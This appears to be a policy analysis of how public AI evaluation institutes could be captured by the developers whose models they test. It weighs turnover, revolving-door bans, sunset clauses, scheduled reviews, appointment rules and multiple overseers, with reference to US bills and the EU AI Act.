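A government can try to keep an agency from growing too close to the firms it oversees by replacing its officials, giving it an end date, or changing who controls it and how many bodies share its work. The earlier illustration of Martimort's model roughly shows how much each remedy would achieve at an AI institute. With a stake of 100, a finding every other year on average and a discount factor of 0.9, a developer can credibly promise an evaluator up to 82 for silence, which the legislature has to match through pay, promotion or professional credit.

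### Shorter stays for evaluators

Staff turnover, like any risk that the relationship will end, has the same effect as a lower discount factor. If an evaluator has a 25% chance of leaving each year and the successor knows nothing of the arrangement, the effective discount factor is 0.675 and the ceiling on credible payments falls from 82 to 51.

| What may end the relationship | Effective discount factor | Largest credible payment on a stake of 100 |
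|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 82 |
| 2% yearly chance that the agency closes | 0.88 | 79 |
| 10% yearly chance that the evaluator leaves | 0.81 | 68 |
| 25% yearly chance that the evaluator leaves | 0.68 | 51 |
| 50% yearly chance that the evaluator leaves | 0.45 | 29 |
| 25% yearly chance, but half of successors take over the understanding | 0.79 | 65 |

Turnover helps less when findings are frequent, as they may be at institutes that test several new models a year. With a finding every year, the ceiling is 90 without turnover and about 68 with a 25% chance of leaving.

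The main drawback is lost expertise. The British institute has about 100 staff, so if 25% left each year, it would have to recruit 25 people a year in competition with AI companies. Suppose this constant recruiting makes the institute less skilled, and it makes a finding in four years out of ten instead of five. The ceiling drops further, to 45, and the legislature's expected spending on rewards falls from 41 a year to 18. But the institute also misses one more finding every ten years. The lower spending is worthwhile only if a missed finding costs the public less than about 230, or 2.3 times what the developer would have gained by hiding it. A missed flaw in a model that can break into company networks could easily cost more.

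Estache and Martimort weighed the same trade-off in 1999 for regulators in general. They argued that when governments cannot commit themselves for long, short contracts are more likely to keep a regulator autonomous, so short appointments may be best. They also noted that regulators' contracts typically run for four to eight years and are often renewable. A renewable term weakens the protection, because an official who wants to stay depends on whoever decides about reappointment.

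A fixed term that nobody can renew should in theory work much better than random turnover. Suppose everyone knows that an evaluator will leave after five years. In the fifth year the developer has no later dealings to protect, so it won't pay, and the evaluator, expecting no payment, reports honestly. The developer then has no fifth-year profits to protect in the fourth year, so it won't pay then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the developer never pays. People seldom reason this far ahead, so the effect is probably weaker in the early years of a term. It also depends on the two sides having nothing to offer each other after the term ends.

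Institutes could keep more of their expertise by rotating evaluators between developers instead of requiring them to leave, as Short and colleagues' findings on factory auditors suggest. But with rotation, more evaluators would learn each company's safeguards and unreleased plans, and a developer that shares its models voluntarily may respond by sharing less. An institute could limit this by keeping one familiar evaluator on each team and changing the others.

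### Rules on later jobs

Short terms can make the revolving door worse. Evaluators who know they will leave in three years have to think about their next employer from the day they arrive, and the most likely employers are the companies whose models they test. Companies can reward leniency with jobs that other officials can see, even when every official is new, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, and this undoes much of the gain from turnover. More departures also give newcomers more examples of lenient officials getting industry jobs.

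The usual answer is a waiting period before officials can work for a developer, but it does little to deter a patient official. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a job worth 100 now is still worth 81 after a two-year wait. The ban may do more to deter recruits. If a former evaluator could earn £500,000 a year at a developer and £150,000 elsewhere, a two-year ban would cost them £700,000 in pay. People who would otherwise join for a government "tour of duty" might not join.

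An employment ban that covers only the companies whose models an evaluator tested would restrict recruits less than a general ban. It would still prevent most rewards for leniency, since OpenAI gains nothing from leniency that an evaluator showed to Anthropic. But the narrow ban conflicts with rotation, because an evaluator who has tested every leading developer's models could not work for any of them. Limiting the ban to companies the evaluator dealt with in the past year would ease the conflict.

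De Chiara and Schwarz's conditional ban, which applies only to officials who reported nothing against the firm, suits AI testing poorly because most evaluations produce both favourable and unfavourable findings.

So far, proposed American laws on AI testing contain more rules for private evaluators than for public ones. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Department of Energy request the code, training data and weights of every model above a size threshold, but it sets no rules on the department's evaluators' terms or later jobs. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations would have to disclose their funding and audit the independence of their own staff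 and leaders, and the department would have to revoke the licence of any that lost its independence from the industry.

The House bill also requires each verifier to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This gives the developer less chance to negotiate the wording of a finished report before officials see it. The developer still chooses the verifier, though, and Short and colleagues found that audits reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

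### Who gains if lawmakers do nothing

A sunset clause affects the hidden bargain less than turnover does. If a legislature reviews institutes every ten years and closes one in five, the chance of closure is about 2% a year, which lowers the ceiling only from 82 to 79. The effect is largest near the expiry date. If a programme expires after seven years and has an 80% chance of renewal, the ceiling is close to 82 in the first year and falls to 65 in the seventh. With a 50% chance, it falls to 41 in the seventh. These figures assume that the legislature's reward for honesty matches the ceiling every year.

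Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has a sunset clause. The bill would create an evaluation programme within 90 days and end it seven years after enactment "unless renewed by Congress". AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted. The clause seems to be more for experimentation than for preventing capture, because the programme's stated purpose is to give Congress data for deciding on permanent rules. The Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days and update the recommendation every year while the programme lasts.

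Two features of the bill would make the end date awkward. The department that runs the programme would also advise Congress on what should follow it, whereas Colorado gives that task to a separate office. The end date also applies only to the programme, and not to the duty to take part, the ban on releasing a model without taking part, or the fine of at least $1 million a day. If Congress let the programme lapse, developers would still have a legal duty to take part in one that no longer existed. A court would probably excuse them, but the bill doesn't settle the question.

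The clause would also let opponents end the programme by blocking its renewal. Renewal would need a majority in both chambers, so either chamber could end the programme by not voting. A hostile president could also end it with a veto, unless Congress had the votes to override. Developers that dislike testing would only need to delay the renewal bill, which is much easier than passing a bill.

An approaching vote can also make an institute more eager to please developers. A developer's secret promises are worth less in the final year, but it can legally offer other help, such as testifying to Congress that the programme is useful. Railroad witnesses gave similar testimony for the ICC in 1950. An institute that expects to need such testimony in year seven has a reason to avoid offending developers in year six.

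Even so, a statute with an end date would make some institutes more secure. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out that the commerce secretary created CAISI, so the same office could close or redirect it at any time. The British institute is in a similar position. Under a seven-year statute, a government that wanted to close an institute early would have to pass a law.

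Lawmakers can also attach a sunset to a limit on regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with a much broader ten-year moratorium, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. If Congress did nothing after three years, the states would regain their powers. Developers that wanted to avoid state rules would therefore need Congress to vote for renewal, whereas under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill they could get the outcome they wanted by preventing a renewal vote.

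The same draft is an example of how legislators can use a law's renewal to win votes for other provisions. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it would also extend a 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law through fiscal 2035. A legislator who cared mainly about cybersecurity might then vote for AI provisions that could not pass alone.

### Reviews without an end date

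The EU chose scheduled reviews for its AI Office. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to evaluate the Office by 2 August 2028 and to assess by 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency. The Commission must also report on enforcement by 2 August 2031. The Office continues whatever the reports find, so staff can plan careers there and nobody can close it by delaying its renewal.

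The Commission will largely be evaluating itself, which is a weakness of the review. According to the annotated text of *Article 92*, references to the AI Office in the Act count as references to the Commission. For the 2028 evaluation, the Commission must ask whether the Office has enough powers and whether to upgrade it and increase its resources, but it need not ask whether the Office has grown too close to developers. An outside reviewer with access to records of which officials dealt with which companies would be better placed to answer that.

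The Commission's power to amend parts of the Act is the reverse of a sunset clause because it continues by default. It lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the end, which leaves Parliament about six months to read the report and decide whether to object. The Council of the European Union (2026) kept this arrangement in the amendments it published in July.

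Those amendments also make leniency easier for outsiders to detect. The Office must publish its decisions to accept commitments, find a breach or close a case for the AI systems it supervises directly, including the companies' names and the main content of each decision. If the Office accepted a vague promise from one developer and fined another for the same conduct, researchers could compare the two cases, as Huntington compared railroads and truckers.

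The *FRONTIER Act* relies on frequent reviews of its rules. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The Commerce Department would review the bill's requirements for developers' risk plans at least once a year. At least every two years, it would review the thresholds that determine which companies and models the law covers, such as training with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the department could only raise these thresholds. If better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing, officials would need a new law to lower the threshold and cover it. Each review could only shrink the group of regulated companies or leave it unchanged, and companies just above the threshold would have a reason to lobby every time.

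| Provision | Date | If lawmakers or officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation programme in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Seven years after enactment | The programme ends |
| Ban on state laws in the Great American AI Act draft | After three years | States regain their powers |
| European Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act | July 2029, then every five years | The power continues |
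| Evaluation of the EU AI Office | August 2028 | The Office continues unchanged |
| Size thresholds in the *FRONTIER Act* | At least every two years | The thresholds stay where they are |

### Who chooses the officials

Estache and Martimort doubted the common advice to choose regulators for their professional qualifications, because experts tend to come from the industry they will regulate and to return to it. Elected regulators are unlikely to be much more independent, because they represent other interests. Estache and Martimort recommended a mix of people: careerists who hope to rise within the agency, professionals who want the respect of their peers, and politicians looking towards their next office. Each kind responds to different pressures, so a firm that can win over one may fail with the others.

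AI institutes depend heavily on professionals, because few career officials can break through a model's safeguards. The institutes could still have technical staff on short appointments run the tests, while career officials with no prospect of a job at a developer decided which results to publish and how to word the summaries. Softening is hardest to detect in those two tasks. The career officials would need enough technical knowledge to notice when a summary understated a result, so the institutes would have to train some of their permanent staff in evaluation.

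According to Estache and Martimort, practitioners and theorists agree that both the executive and the legislature should take part in choosing regulators. The American proposals depart from this advice. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft would write CAISI into law under a director appointed by the commerce secretary. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, the same secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would license the verifiers. A company with influence over the secretary would not need to persuade anyone else. Requiring the Senate to confirm these officials would add a second check, but it would also slow appointments and leave posts vacant while senators argued.

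They also recommend arm's-length control. For an AI institute, this could mean that ministers set its tasks and budget but cannot alter or delay individual findings. The rule would protect critical findings from a government that wants to please developers. It would also make it harder for a new government to correct an institute that had drifted towards the companies, so it works best alongside an outside review.

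### Several bodies with a view of the same developer

Estache and Martimort also suggest dividing oversight among several regulators, each with information about only part of the firm. No single regulator can then hide everything, and with partial information each finds it harder to judge how much the firm would gain from its silence.

The gain is easiest to calculate when two bodies hold the same evidence and either can report it. The developer then has to buy silence from both. Its promises cannot credibly exceed 82 in total, so if it divides them equally, it can promise each body no more than 41. The legislature can secure a report by offering slightly more than 41 to whichever body reports first. But duplicate testing costs money and takes up the developer's time, and the two bodies might learn to trust each other and both stay silent.

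Such an arrangement already exists informally, because the British institute and CAISI both test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, this second check will disappear.

State governments could provide another safeguard against capture. The *FRONTIER Act* would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers that broke its transparency rules. But if the federal attorney general sued first, states could not sue over the same violations while the federal case was pending, and any existing state case would have to pause. A federal official who wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue it and settle for a small penalty. Letting states continue their cases when a court found the federal settlement inadequate would close this gap.

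Reorganising an agency is the most drastic remedy, but it tends to break fewer relationships than it appears to. When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, the safety staff moved to the new regulator and went on dealing with the same companies. In the illustration, a reorganisation that came unpredictably about once every ten years and broke half the relationships would lower the ceiling only from 82 to 75. A split can still be worthwhile as a way to separate testing from promotion. CAISI and the British institute both belong to departments that also want their national AI industries to grow.

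### An adviser and a gatekeeper need different protections

For a body that only gives advice, the stake in capturing it is usually small and the evaluators' skill matters most. Strict term limits and general job bans would do more harm by deterring recruits than good by preventing capture. It would do better to rotate evaluators among the developers they test, briefly bar them from joining a company they have just tested, and have someone without industry ties decide what to publish. Its larger weaknesses are that developers give it access voluntarily and that it has no statute. A legal right to test models would stop developers from retaliating by withdrawing access, which is their easiest option, and a statute with a distant end date would protect the body from a sudden change of government.

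Officials at a body that can hold back a release face much larger temptations. The hypothetical developer facing a 19-day removal of its model could credibly promise about $78 million to avoid it. A 25% turnover rate would lower the figure to $48 million, still far more than any government could pay its staff for honesty. Turnover alone is therefore not enough, and the law has to reduce what one official can give away.

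Giving two bodies a say would help only if either one can hold a model back, because the developer then has to win over both. Requiring both to agree would let a developer avoid a block by winning over just one. Letting either body block a model protects the public better against leniency, but it also gives a president who dislikes a company an extra way to block it, so developers would need published criteria, written reasons and a fast appeal to a court. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the *FRONTIER Act* would instead let the commerce secretary suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, which concentrates the power worth capturing in one office.

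Fixed, non-renewable terms make more sense for the few officials who sign release decisions than for the evaluators who supply the evidence. The officials' work depends less on scarce technical skill, and there are few enough of them that the government could afford to pair generous salaries with a long ban on industry jobs. Paying ten of them an extra $1 million a year each would cost $10 million, about as much as CAISI was due to receive in 2026.

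Martimort's approach also implies that a gatekeeper should have less discretion as it ages, but AI changes so fast that narrow rules can soon become obsolete. Rewriting the approval criteria on a schedule, with an outside reviewer and the power to tighten as well as loosen them, would suit a gatekeeper better than a sunset clause. If the gatekeeper's authority expired, every developer could release models without its approval, so the industry would have more to gain from blocking one renewal bill than from winning over any single official.
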